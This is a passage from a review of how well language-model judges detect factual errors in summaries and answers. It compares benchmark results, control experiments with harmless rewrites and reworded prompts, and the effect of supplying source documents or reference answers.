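The miss rate with a reference is low partly because the stricter definition of a pass requires a perfect 10. GPT-4 Turbo gave a 10 to 53 of the 483 answers with factual errors and a 9 to another 108. If a 9 also counted as a pass, a third of the wrong answers would pass.

The harmless rewrites show how often accepting only a 10 leads to false alarms. Most are paraphrases that keep all the facts, so a judge should leave the score unchanged, call the rewrite equal to the original, or give it full marks, depending on the set-up. The table compares these results with how often judges detect factual errors. The balanced accuracies are approximate because the harmless rewrites come from every kind of task in FBI.

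| Judge and set-up | Factual errors caught | Harmless rewrites accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, rating, plain prompt | 46% | 71% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, rating, specific prompt with rubric | 24% | 97% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, choosing, no explanation | 48% | 93% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, choosing, specific prompt with rules | 58% | 72% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with a reference | 89% | 63% | 0.76 |
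| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a reference | 93% | 33% | 0.63 |
| Llama 3 70B, with a reference | 99% | 13% | 0.56 |

Llama 3 70B had by far the lowest miss rate and the lowest balanced accuracy in the table. Without a reference, it lowered its score for only 58 of the 443 corrupted answers it scored. With one, it gave a 10 to only six of 458, but it also gave less than 10 to 87% of the harmless rewrites. More than half of the wrong answers got a 9, so the model seems mainly to have become less likely to give a 10 to anything that differed from the reference.

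GPT-4 Turbo did improve with the reference, from a balanced accuracy of about 0.6 to 0.76. But the reference was the original answer before it was corrupted, which someone checking a new summary wouldn't have.

### Small errors in Korean answers

A reference written separately may help much less. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) planted errors in model-written answers to open questions, many of them about Korean culture. They started with 106 answers that people had rated above 4 out of 5, and dropped 18 because the task, such as writing an imaginary story, didn't suit factual errors. An annotator then corrupted a word, a sentence or a whole paragraph in each of the other 88. One word-level change dates the start of Japanese colonial rule in Korea to 1110 instead of 1910. A paragraph-level change swaps the descriptions of Korean and French gardens throughout.

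Three reviewers checked the corrupted passages, and the researchers kept only the 54 that all three recognised as false. They discarded the other 34, so even people looking at the altered passage often failed to agree that it was wrong. The remaining errors should have been relatively easy to recognise.

The researchers then read the judges' feedback and counted how often it identified the error.

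| Size of the error | Answers | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| Sentence | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Paragraph | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| All | 54 | 9 | 9 |

Each judge named 17% of the errors. With only 54 answers, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 29%, but the difference between word-level and paragraph-level errors is too large to be due to chance.

The poor result doesn't necessarily conflict with FBI, even though the published prompt for this task includes a reference answer, because the two kinds of reference are very different. In FBI, the reference matched the corrupted answer almost word for word. Here GPT-4 drafted the references with the help of web searches, and the researchers revised them. Two good answers comparing Korean and French gardens can make many different points, so a reference might not include the fact that was altered. The prompt also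 told the judge to assess the answer strictly by a rubric shared across several questions, so a judge might have noticed a wrong date but left it out as irrelevant.

When the judges saw the original and corrupted answers together, without a separate reference, GPT-4o identified 26 of the 54 errors and Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 32. GPT-4o chose the original in 67% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o gave a false reason for its choice in 13 cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 16. Son and colleagues didn't test harmless edits in this experiment, so it doesn't measure how often the judges raise false alarms.

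### The same judges with and without the source

Neither FBI nor KUDGE (Son and colleagues' collection) provides a source document, so they can't show what one adds. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested this directly by giving the same judge the same text and instructions, once with the material the text was based on and once without it. All three researchers work for a company, Hosho.

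Their clearest result comes from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of statements from 11 datasets. People had labelled each statement as supported or unsupported by a document. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each judge 1,100 of these statements, half of which were supported.

Without the document, the judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587, not far above guessing. With it, the range was 0.775 to 0.795. Paying for a stronger model did almost nothing to make up for the missing document, although list prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17.

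Showing the judge the document reduced false alarms more than misses. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main judge in the study, wrongly flagged 43% of supported statements without the document and 15% with it. These rates and its balanced accuracy imply that it missed about 42% of unsupported statements without the document and about 26% with it. The 26% is close to the 24% of errors that Claude Sonnet 5.5 missed when it gave a plain verdict on SummEdits.

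A judge can have a low miss rate without seeing the source. The same researchers gave Gemini 632 sentences from the news summaries in FRANK and asked it to list errors. Without the article, it caught 93% of the wrong sentences, but only because it flagged most sentences, including 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it caught fewer of the wrong sentences (84%) but flagged only 31% of the correct ones, which made it a much better judge.

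This helps to explain why FBI found high miss rates and this experiment found low ones, although neither judge had a source. A judge that can't check a statement has to fall back on some default. GPT-4 Turbo usually accepted the answer, whereas Gemini usually objected. The wording of the task probably contributed too, since FBI asked for a quality score and Kumar and colleagues asked for a list of errors. Kumar and colleagues also ran Gemini three times on each summary and counted complaints from any run, which raises both detection and false alarms.

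Showing the judge the question can also make it flag more correct answers as wrong. On HaluEval, which pairs correct answers with false ones, Gemini wrongly flagged 20% of the correct answers when it saw only the answer. When it also saw the question, still without any supporting material, it flagged 54%. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to produce its own answer and reject anything different, although the two prompts also differed in wording.

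### Adding a reference to the source

Giving the judge a human-written summary of the article as extra help made it perform worse on the FRANK sentences. Many evaluation systems already have such a summary for each article, so this is a natural thing to try.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash saw the summary and | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
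| A reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| The article and a reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Showing the judge the reference as well as the article removed about three-quarters of the improvement from showing the article alone. This is probably because two accurate summaries can include different facts. A reference for the council report might give the vote and the cost but leave out the storm. If a new summary mentions the storm, a judge that relies on the reference will call that sentence unsupported, even though the report supports it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that judges rely on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than finding the right passage in an article, but they didn't test that explanation.

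Two repeat runs of the conditions with a reference gave almost the same scores. But the result comes from one model and one collection, and a small language model decided which sentence each complaint referred to. When a different model did this matching, the share of wrong sentences the judge was credited with catching fell by about 20 percentage points, with and without the article. The exact rates in the table are therefore uncertain, though the large rise in false alarms is hard to dismiss.

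References work better where only one answer is correct. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, Gemini reached a balanced accuracy of 0.852 when shown the supporting material and 0.919 when shown the reference answer instead. Some of that gain is trivial, because a correct answer repeats the reference. With the reference, Gemini also caught slightly more of the false answers, 88% compared with 85%.

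A short reference answer can cause false alarms, even for questions with an official answer. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested a language model as a judge of answers to Korean legal questions and found that it tended to reject correct answers that gave more detail than the official one. The model agreed with people in 88% of cases overall.

Incomplete material can also hide errors. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026), judges checked answers about which document specified a given internet standard on a given date. Some answers wrongly cited a document that a later one had already replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. In one condition, they also saw a line from a record of replacements. For 24 of the wrong answers, the researchers had deleted the relevant entry, so the record listed the old document as still in force.

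| Judge | Errors caught from the texts alone | Errors caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

These models are much newer than those in FBI, and two of them caught nearly every error until they received the record. The task isn't summary checking, but the judges made the same mistake as in the FRANK experiment, treating a gap in the extra material as evidence. A fact missing from the reference summary looked unsupported, and a replacement missing from the record looked as if it had never happened.

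Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost detections for every judge except Gemma, but it also led to some false alarms. A similar warning about reference summaries might help, but leaving those summaries out is simpler when the judge already has the source.

### How much of the source the judge needs

Long sources are expensive to process, so Kumar and colleagues also tested whether Gemini could judge answers using extracts instead of the full source. They used 166 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which models answer questions from retrieved passages and people mark the errors. For each claim in an answer, they selected the three most closely related sentences from the passages. The selected sentences made up 11% of the source.

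| Gemini 2.5 Flash saw | Marked errors found | False alarms per accurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| Only the selected 11% | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| Everything except the selected 11% | 87.0% | Nearly three times as many as with the whole source |
| The whole source, with numbered sentences and a citation required for each complaint | 92.2% | 2.88 |

The judge found 98% as many errors with only the extracts as it did with the whole source, and 94% as many with everything except the extracts. A judge that can't find support for a statement tends to flag it, and some of the statements it flags happen to be wrong. The false alarms are better evidence that the extracts contained most of what the judge needed, since they rose only a little with the extracts alone and nearly tripled without them. These false-alarm rates are rough, however, because only 33 of the answers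 were free of errors.

Giving the judge the wrong source can appear to improve detection if false alarms are not counted. In a related test, Gemini found 61% of the errors with no source and 76% with passages that belonged to a different question, but its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per accurate answer. With the right passages, it found 92% of the errors and raised 7.5 false alarms per accurate answer.

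Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 specific predictions before running the relevant experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the standard they had set, and 50 went in the predicted direction. The prediction about extracts failed because false alarms rose instead of staying level. Most of the numerical predictions they derived from a theory of control systems also failed.

Reporting so many failures makes the paper more credible, but the failures also mean that its theory deserves little weight. The predictions for the comparison on LLM-AggreFact held. So did those for the comparison on reference summaries, although the researchers had already seen results for FRANK with and without the article when they made them. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm the dates.

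### What "over half" means for checking summaries

The miss rate from FBI doesn't apply to a judge that has the source. It measures whether GPT-4 Turbo knew enough to recognise a false statement and then lowered a general quality score because of it. A judge that checks the council summary against the report has to find the right sentence and compare the figures, which requires no knowledge of the council, and it usually gives a verdict on accuracy alone. Its success depends on other factors, such as the length of the report and whether the report contains another sum that the judge could mistake for the right one.

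Judges that have the source can still miss more than half of small errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash missed 57% of the single-phrase errors in SummExecEdit when given the source document, although GPT-4's balanced accuracy of 82.4% on SummEdits suggests that judges can do much better. Results like Gemini's are the right evidence for a claim that judges miss most small errors in summaries. FBI is good evidence about a different and common practice, in which a judge rates a chatbot's answers without supporting material. Its finding about explanations is also relevant to summary checking, because a judge that has the source can still mention an error and leave the score unchanged.

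Giving the judge the source doesn't guarantee that it will use it well. On the summarisation part of HaluEval, Gemini's balanced accuracy was 0.689 without the article and 0.700 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Asking the judge to restate the article first lowered the score to 0.665. Kumar and colleagues think the articles were too long for Gemini to use well. The planted errors may also have been partly recognisable from the summaries alone, since 0.689 is high for a judge that hasn't seen the article.

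## Control experiments with harmless edits and reworded prompts

A judge's rating can fall after an experimenter plants an error even if the judge hasn't noticed it. The edit changes the wording as well as the facts, and many judges give different ratings when asked the same question twice. Falls in ratings are therefore evidence of detection only if they are larger or more common than those that follow harmless changes.

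Suppose a judge rates 100 accurate summaries from 0 to 100. The experimenter then submits each summary again in three versions.

| Version submitted | Summaries whose rating falls |
|---|---|
| The same text, unchanged | 20 |
| A harmless rewording | 30 |
| The text with one planted error | 50 |

A harmless rewording lowered 30 of the 100 ratings, so many of the 50 that fell when the summary contained an error would probably have fallen anyway. If noticing an error is independent of these other causes, the share of errors noticed, *s*, satisfies 1 − (1 − 0.30)(1 − *s*) = 0.50, so *s* is 0.20/0.70, or about 29%.

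Ratings from model judges can be noisy. When Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rate answers from memory with a plain prompt, it lowered its score for 46% of the answers with factual errors but also changed its score for 29% of the harmless rewrites.

### Real corrections and harmless rewrites

In work presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, Ramprasad and Wallace directly compared factual corrections with harmless rewrites. They took pairs of faulty and corrected summaries from GenAudit, a collection of model-written summaries of news articles, Reddit posts and clinical conversations. A language model produced the harmless rewrites by reordering or simplifying sentences, using synonyms or narrowing the vocabulary.

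The prompted judge, GPT-4o-mini, used a prompt from *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* It was compared with QuestEval, which generates and answers questions, an entailment-based version of SummaC, and three models trained to score text: UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Only GPT-4o-mini consistently gave higher scores after real corrections while keeping its scores fairly steady after harmless rewrites. QuestEval's scores did not respond meaningfully to the corrections. UniEval and MiniCheck often gave lower scores when a rewrite expressed the same fact with a negation, for example when a statement that someone was mistaken about the date of a test was changed to say that they did not realise it was on another day. Some trained metrics' scores can rise without any gain in accuracy.

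This is good evidence that a prompted judge responds to facts as well as to wording, but it doesn't show how many errors the judge noticed. Ramprasad and Wallace compared average changes in score, which can hide corrections that the judge ignored. It is also unclear which model wrote the rewrites, because the main text names GPT-4 and the appendix names GPT-4o-mini. If the appendix is right, the judge was scoring its own rewording, which could make its scores look more stable than they would be with rewording from another source.

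*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for edits to scientific sentences. One model writes the edits, a second model from a different family checks them, and the judges come from a third family. The checking model accepts a harmless edit only if both versions contain the same numbers, names and findings, apply to the same population and conditions, and are equally formal.

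Newer judges can also give similar results after rewording, at least on average. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports how often GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 found the faulty step in 285 logs of AI agents at work. GPT-4.1 found it in 174 of the original logs, and in 178 after another model had reworded the reasoning at that step. Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 167 before the rewording and 168 after. Individual verdicts could still have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out in these totals, and finding a faulty step is a different task from checking a summary.

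Ratings on a scale may be less steady than yes-or-no verdicts. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on paraphrases and changes of length and layout. The judges were fairly robust when deciding whether a response was harmful, but much less so when marking school essays from 1 to 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected mark to only four of ten paraphrased essays, though with so few essays the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. On most of the tasks, extra spaces and blank lines reduced the judges' reliability more than paraphrasing did.

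### Cases where surface cues fail

A metric can agree with human labels without checking any facts if wrong summaries tend to look different from accurate ones. To find out how much surface features reveal, Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small classifier to predict people's labels from features such as these:

- how many word pairs the summary shares with the source
- what share of its names occur in the source
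- how many of its words are new
- how much shorter it is than the source

They then sorted summaries by how well the classifier did. They called a summary "easy" if the classifier was confident and correct, "hard" if it was confident and wrong, and "medium" otherwise.

All six methods had their highest ROC AUC on the easy summaries. QuestEval and SummaC dropped sharply on the hard ones. GPT-4o-mini, UniEval and MiniCheck dropped less but still had difficulty.

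Many small errors are hard in this sense. Almost every word in the corrupted council summary, including the wrong figure, also appears in the newspaper report, so the summary looks accurate on the surface.

Part of the drop in scores may come from mistakes in the human labels. Suppose annotators miss an error that makes a summary look unlike its source. The classifier will probably label the summary inconsistent, and the mismatch with the human label will put it in the hard group. A judge that correctly finds the error will then be marked wrong. Wrong labels are therefore more common in the hard group, and even a perfect judge would score lower there. Label mistakes don't explain why some methods' scores fell much further than others'.

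### Harmless edits to summaries of long documents

In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) applied seven of the same kinds of rewriting to summaries of science-fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and computer-science papers. The sources averaged between 6,000 and 15,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), too many for most of the metrics to read at once, so a program found the passages in the source most similar to each summary sentence. The metric scored the sentence against each passage, and the program kept the highest score. It then averaged these scores across the summary's sentences.

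The six metrics were BARTScore, two versions of SummaC, AlignScore, UniEval and MiniCheck. None was a general model working from a prompt. The closest was MiniCheck, in this case a 7-billion-parameter language model trained specifically to check claims. The results therefore provide no direct evidence about how steady a prompted judge would be on long documents.

All six metrics changed their scores for some harmless edits. AlignScore often gave lower scores to paraphrased or shortened summaries of court judgments, and UniEval gave lower scores to summaries with reworded negations in all three domains. BARTScore and MiniCheck looked steadier, but their scores for the original summaries suggest that in some cases this was not because they handled harmless edits better.

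| Metric | Stories | Research papers | Court judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| MiniCheck | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| AlignScore | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| UniEval | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

These scores are averages from runs in which the program supplied single source sentences without their neighbours. BARTScore fell after nearly every kind of edit to the summaries of court judgments. It stayed about level in the other two domains, where it had started at 0.03 and had almost no room to fall. A metric that gives nearly everything a low score will pass a test of stability even if it is useless for finding errors. MiniCheck's one clear weakness, reworded negation, was also worst for the court judgments, where its scores started highest.

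Another problem with the negation results is that some of the "harmless" edits changed the facts. In one published example, the original says that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid flow, usually in large datasets. The rewritten version says that they "do not learn from observations" and changes the large datasets to small ones. A metric should give this summary a lower score. Mujahid and colleagues ran an automatic check and found more contradictions after this kind of rewriting than after the others. They argue that negated sentences can look contradictory in isolation while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning, which may often be true but isn't in this example.

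The experiment also had no summaries with planted or corrected errors, so it can show that a score changes when it shouldn't, but not whether an error would have changed it more.

### Judges that disagree with themselves

The simplest control is to ask the same question again. Haldar and Hockenmaier did this three times with each summary in the six datasets of the SummaC benchmark. They measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement. The next table gives alpha and shows roughly how often two runs would disagree, assuming the judge flags half of the summaries.

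| Judge | Alpha | Verdicts that differ between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller, distilled version) | 0.63 | 19% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 11% |

Llama 3.1 could easily pass an accurate summary once and fail the same summary the next time. In a test of minimal pairs, the changed verdict would look like a detected error.

The prompt may have caused some of this disagreement, because it listed "key points missing from the summary" among the inconsistencies to look for. Every summary leaves something out, so the verdict depended partly on which points the judge treated as important. On the SummEval collection, the researchers used a narrower prompt that covered only contradictions and invented facts, with a rating from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 gave consistent ratings when they repeated this task, but much less consistent ones when they rated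 fluency.

Adding worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning barely changed the agreement, even for Llama 3.1, which doesn't reason at length unless asked. Turning off random sampling makes a model give the same answer each time but doesn't improve the answer. The table gives balanced accuracy as a percentage.

| Judge | One run (average) | Sampling off | Majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
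| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 | 58.4 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8 | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 | 79.2 | 80.6 |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off sampling hurts performance. The losses compared with a single run are 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than the usual variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude that turning off sampling makes no clear difference. The gain from a majority vote is more convincing, but still only 1 to 2.5 points.

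Voting helps so little because it corrects only occasional mistakes, and a good judge repeats most of its mistakes from run to run. Under the same rough assumption as before, if one run of Qwen3-32B gives the wrong verdict on a summary, another run has about a 74% chance of getting it wrong too.

### Rewording the prompt

A judge's verdict can also depend on how the experimenter words the prompt. Measuring this also requires repeated runs, because a judge may change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges each item four times, twice with one prompt and twice with a reworded one. They subtracted the agreement between verdicts from identical prompts from the agreement between verdicts from different prompts, so the result is negative if rewording causes extra disagreement.

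In one of the two relevant tasks, the judge answered yes or no to whether a statement was true, without being given a source. In the other, it rated the coherence of SummEval summaries from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched.

| Judge | True or false: same prompt | True or false: reworded | Coherence: same prompt | Coherence: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 97.6 | 90.2 | 84.0 |
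| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.0 | 96.0 | 91.6 | 73.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2 | 94.8 | 90.4 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0 | 95.2 | 99.2 | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.2 | 90.4 | 74.2 | 72.0 |

Rewording the prompts lowered agreement by an average of 5.7 points on the true-or-false questions and 18.1 points on the coherence ratings. Having five possible answers instead of two doesn't fully explain the gap, because agreement on coherence still fell the most when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced its scale to two categories. The gap may also arise because coherence is a vaguer idea than truth.

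A small drop in agreement after rewording can be misleading if the judge is already inconsistent. Rewording lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's agreement on coherence by only 2.2 points, but the model gave the same rating to an identical prompt just 74% of the time, so its agreement had less room to fall. The researchers therefore left results out of their main averages when a judge gave the same rating to an identical prompt less than 90% of the time.

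Subasic and colleagues tested five older models on more kinds of judgement, using an original prompt and four rewordings for each. When they ran one prompt five times, the ratings agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89. Agreement was much lower across the five wordings, with an average kappa of 0.40 in their breakdown by task and 0.24 in their headline result. The exact size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but it is large on either figure.

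The task most like checking a summary was groundedness, in which the judge rated from 1 to 5 how well the supplied evidence supported an answer. Kappa averaged 0.69, by far the highest of the eight kinds of judgement in the breakdown, and ranged from 0.55 for GPT-4o to 0.90 for Kimi K2.5. People who rated answers under reworded instructions reached 0.80. The researchers also collected consistency ratings of SummEval summaries, but the breakdown doesn't list them separately, so groundedness is the best available guide to how much rewording changes such ratings.

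Some of this movement comes from differences in meaning between the prompts rather than faults in the judges. In one pair, the reworded prompt replaced "understandable" with "clear and easy to comprehend", which is a stricter standard. One groundedness prompt defined a 4 as having "minor unsupported details", while another defined it only as "mostly grounded". A judge that found one wrong date could reasonably give different marks under these two prompts. Annotators rated the pairs of prompts 76 out of 100 for equivalence, which is high but still allows for real differences in meaning.

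Rewording the prompt can also change which summariser appears best. When the researchers ranked four models by the quality of their summaries, the models' positions changed in 40% of comparisons between prompts. This matters most if the models were far apart in quality, since small changes in the ratings would be enough to reorder models that were nearly tied.

### Combining several wordings

No wording was consistently best, so Subasic and colleagues tried combining the ratings from all five. They measured how well the results correlated with human scores on three collections of conversations.

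| Method | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt only | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Average of five prompts | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Rating shared by more than half of the prompts | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| The same, with the average where there is no such rating | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The researchers recommend the third method, which has the highest correlations. But it gives no rating when the ratings from different prompts fail to agree, which happened in 41% of cases on tasks with more than two possible answers. Those are probably the hardest cases, and leaving them out would make any judge look better. When the researchers filled the gaps with averages, the method did worse than simple averaging on two of the three collections. Averaging all five ratings is therefore safer for anyone who needs a rating for every summary.

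The improvement may come from asking five times rather than from rewording the prompt. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their method with five runs of a single prompt, and a majority vote over identical runs also helped in Haldar and Hockenmaier's experiment. Either method multiplies the number of model calls, though a small model trained to predict when extra prompts were needed reduced the average from five calls to about two.

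### Which detections exceed the noise

Large differences in how judges rate accurate and inaccurate summaries remain after these comparisons. SummExecEdit already has a control, because its accurate summaries contain harmless edits. On it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged wrong summaries about nine times as often as accurate ones, and GPT-4o nearly three times as often. Random variation or an unlucky choice of words could not plausibly explain these gaps, or those in Claude Sonnet 5.5's plain verdicts on SummEdits and in the scores from *SLS-Bench*.

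The controls undermine some of the weaker results. Llama 3.1 8B's high sensitivity on SummExecEdit means little, because the model flagged accurate summaries almost as often as wrong ones. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, antonyms lowered GPT-3's ratings, but synonyms lowered them about as much, so the drop is poor evidence that GPT-3 noticed a change of meaning.

Ratings that fall steadily over several levels of error are harder to assess. In Gharsallah and colleagues' experiment, the decline from an accurate answer to one with most of its facts wrong is too large to dismiss as noise. The drop after the first few errors could be much closer in size to the effect of paraphrasing the accurate answer a second time, but the experiment didn't include a second paraphrase.

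Small differences between judges also deserve little weight when each judge was tested with only one prompt wording. On SummExecEdit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one percentage point more accurate than GPT-4o. If a new wording changed 6% of a judge's verdicts, its accuracy could move by up to six points, though usually by much less, because some changes would correct mistakes and others would introduce them. A modest shift could reverse the order of these two judges, but it would not explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed nearly half of the errors.

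## Comparisons with errors that people marked in real summaries

Researchers also test whether judges notice the errors that summarisers make by themselves, rather than planted ones. They pay people to mark the errors in summaries and compare the judge's verdicts with those marks. This avoids unnatural edits, but the results depend on how well people mark the errors.

### A near-zero result on FRANK

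The bleakest figures come from Fu, Laskar and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?* They had three models rate news summaries from FRANK, Pagnoni and colleagues' collection of 2,250 human-marked summaries, for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The partial correlation with human judgements was 0.09 for GPT-4, 0.02 for GPT-3.5 and −0.09 for PaLM 2. (The published p-values fit a sample of about 1,570 summaries, so these figures probably cover only part of the collection.)

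A partial correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings agree once the influence of a third variable is removed. FRANK needs this because it combines the output of nine systems on two news collections. One of these, XSum, has far more errors, so a judge can agree with people fairly well just by telling the two apart. With one variable to control for, the formula is

r(judge, human | collection) = (r_jh − r_jc × r_hc) / √((1 − r_jc²)(1 − r_hc²))

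where r_jh is the ordinary correlation between judge and human, and r_jc and r_hc are their correlations with the collection. Suppose judge and human correlate at 0.50, and each correlates at 0.70 with the collection. The partial correlation is (0.50 − 0.49)/0.51, or 0.02, so nearly all the apparent agreement came from telling the collections apart.

This test is demanding, and Pagnoni and colleagues had found that no older metric reached 0.3 on it. It also gives a judge no credit for recognising that one system is worse than another. But it is a sensible control for checking whether a judge notices errors in individual summaries.

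Still, the result is better evidence about one way of prompting the models than about the models themselves. Luo and colleagues, using ChatGPT, had found correlations of 0.50 and 0.34 within the same two news collections. They didn't control for the individual systems, but that seems unlikely to account for the whole difference. Fu and colleagues told the model to rate "without any explanation", and their only worked example was an accurate summary with a rating of 5. If the model mostly copied the 5, its ratings would hardly vary and couldn't correlate with anything.

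The results for separate error types are weak evidence either way. For GPT-3.5, the rank correlation was 0.37 for errors of circumstance, 0.28 for errors in the links between statements and −0.27 for wrong pronouns and other references. The ordinary (Pearson) correlations for the same three types were all between 0.01 and 0.03. Most summaries contain no error of any given type, so most ranks are tied, and the rank correlations may be further from zero only because of these ties.

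Fu and colleagues tried a second method, in which the model wrote a question about the summary, answered it from the article, and compared that answer with the summary's. It did no better than the first method. But the prompt asked for just one question per summary, so the method would have missed an error anywhere else in the summary.

They concluded that current models have a "fundamental limitation" in assessing factuality. Their evidence shows only that three models from 2023, rating quickly and without reasoning, were useless at judging summaries by systems that were already old. Other researchers soon got much better results from GPT-4 on real errors, though not on all of them.

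### Interviews and council meetings

Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) built *TOFUEVAL* from 100 transcripts of broadcast interviews and city council meetings. GPT-3.5 Turbo and four small open models wrote summaries of under 50 words, each about one topic in the transcript. About three-quarters of the topics were central to the conversation, and the others came up only in passing. Professional linguists marked every summary sentence as consistent or inconsistent with the transcript and explained each error.

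The judges received no worked examples. They checked one sentence at a time, and a summary failed if any of its sentences did. These are the percentages of wrong summaries that they missed and of accurate summaries that they wrongly flagged:

| Summaries | GPT-4: missed | GPT-4: false alarms | GPT-3.5 Turbo: missed | GPT-3.5 Turbo: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, main topic | 69.0 | 3.5 | 69.6 | 11.2 |
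| Interviews, marginal topic | 29.7 | 12.5 | 42.2 | 26.2 |
| Council meetings, main topic | 46.1 | 4.5 | 48.4 | 25.3 |
| Council meetings, marginal topic | 26.1 | 7.8 | 24.9 | 43.7 |

GPT-4 missed more than two-thirds of the wrong summaries about the main topic of an interview, and fewer than a third of those about a marginal topic. The transcripts, the summarisers and the judge were the same. What differed was the kind of error. When a transcript barely mentioned a topic, the summarisers padded the summary with outside information, and all the judges found this type of error the easiest to detect. Summaries of main topics had a wider mixture of errors, including these:

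- **Reasoning:** a summary said that three carmakers planned to cut 300,000 jobs, when the figures in the transcript add up to 100,000.
- **Shift of meaning:** a trial was about to "begin", when it was about to resume.
- **Wrong reference:** a summary called the current fleet over budget, when the speaker meant the fleet that would replace it.
- **Opinion as fact:** a summary stated a guest's view of the airlines as if it were established.

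These each change a few words and leave the sentence sounding plausible, so they are more like the wrong figure in the council example than the padding is.

The judges in Peisakhovsky and colleagues' study most often missed added details, but those details were true. Small models from 2023, writing about a topic they had almost no material on, would have added many details that were unfamiliar or false.

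Tang and colleagues report that older metrics, such as AlignScore, were better than language models at catching every type of error. These metrics did catch more errors, but they also flagged far more summaries overall, accurate or not. On main-topic summaries of interviews, AlignScore missed 27.4% of the wrong summaries and flagged 41.6% of the accurate ones. Its balanced accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 63.7% for GPT-4.

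GPT-4's balanced accuracy on main topics of council meetings fell from 74.7% when it checked one sentence at a time to 56.6% when it gave a single verdict on the whole summary. It fell in the other three groups too. Splitting a summary into sentences therefore seems to help a judge that answers without reasoning first, although Peisakhovsky and colleagues found no general benefit from splitting it further into claims. Asking for a short explanation after each verdict made little difference. When Tang and colleagues compared 20 of GPT-4's explanations with the linguists', 80% identified the same error.

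### Newer judges and named error types

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not do much better on a stricter set of conversations. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, February 2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to summarise 192 conversations between people and AI assistants. Annotators looked for ten types of error. Four judges, each given worked examples, then checked every sentence five times.

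The researchers first asked only whether a summary contained a hallucination. They compared a prompt with a basic definition (the sentence contradicts the conversation or adds to it) with prompts that named specific error types from TofuEval's list, FineSurE's list, and their own. The table gives balanced accuracy for whole summaries as a percentage.

| Judge | Basic definition | TofuEval types | FineSurE types | DIAL-SUMMER types |
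|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.4 | 64.8 | 66.5 | 68.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.4 | 63.8 | 57.4 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 60.1 | 61.3 | 60.9 | 63.3 |

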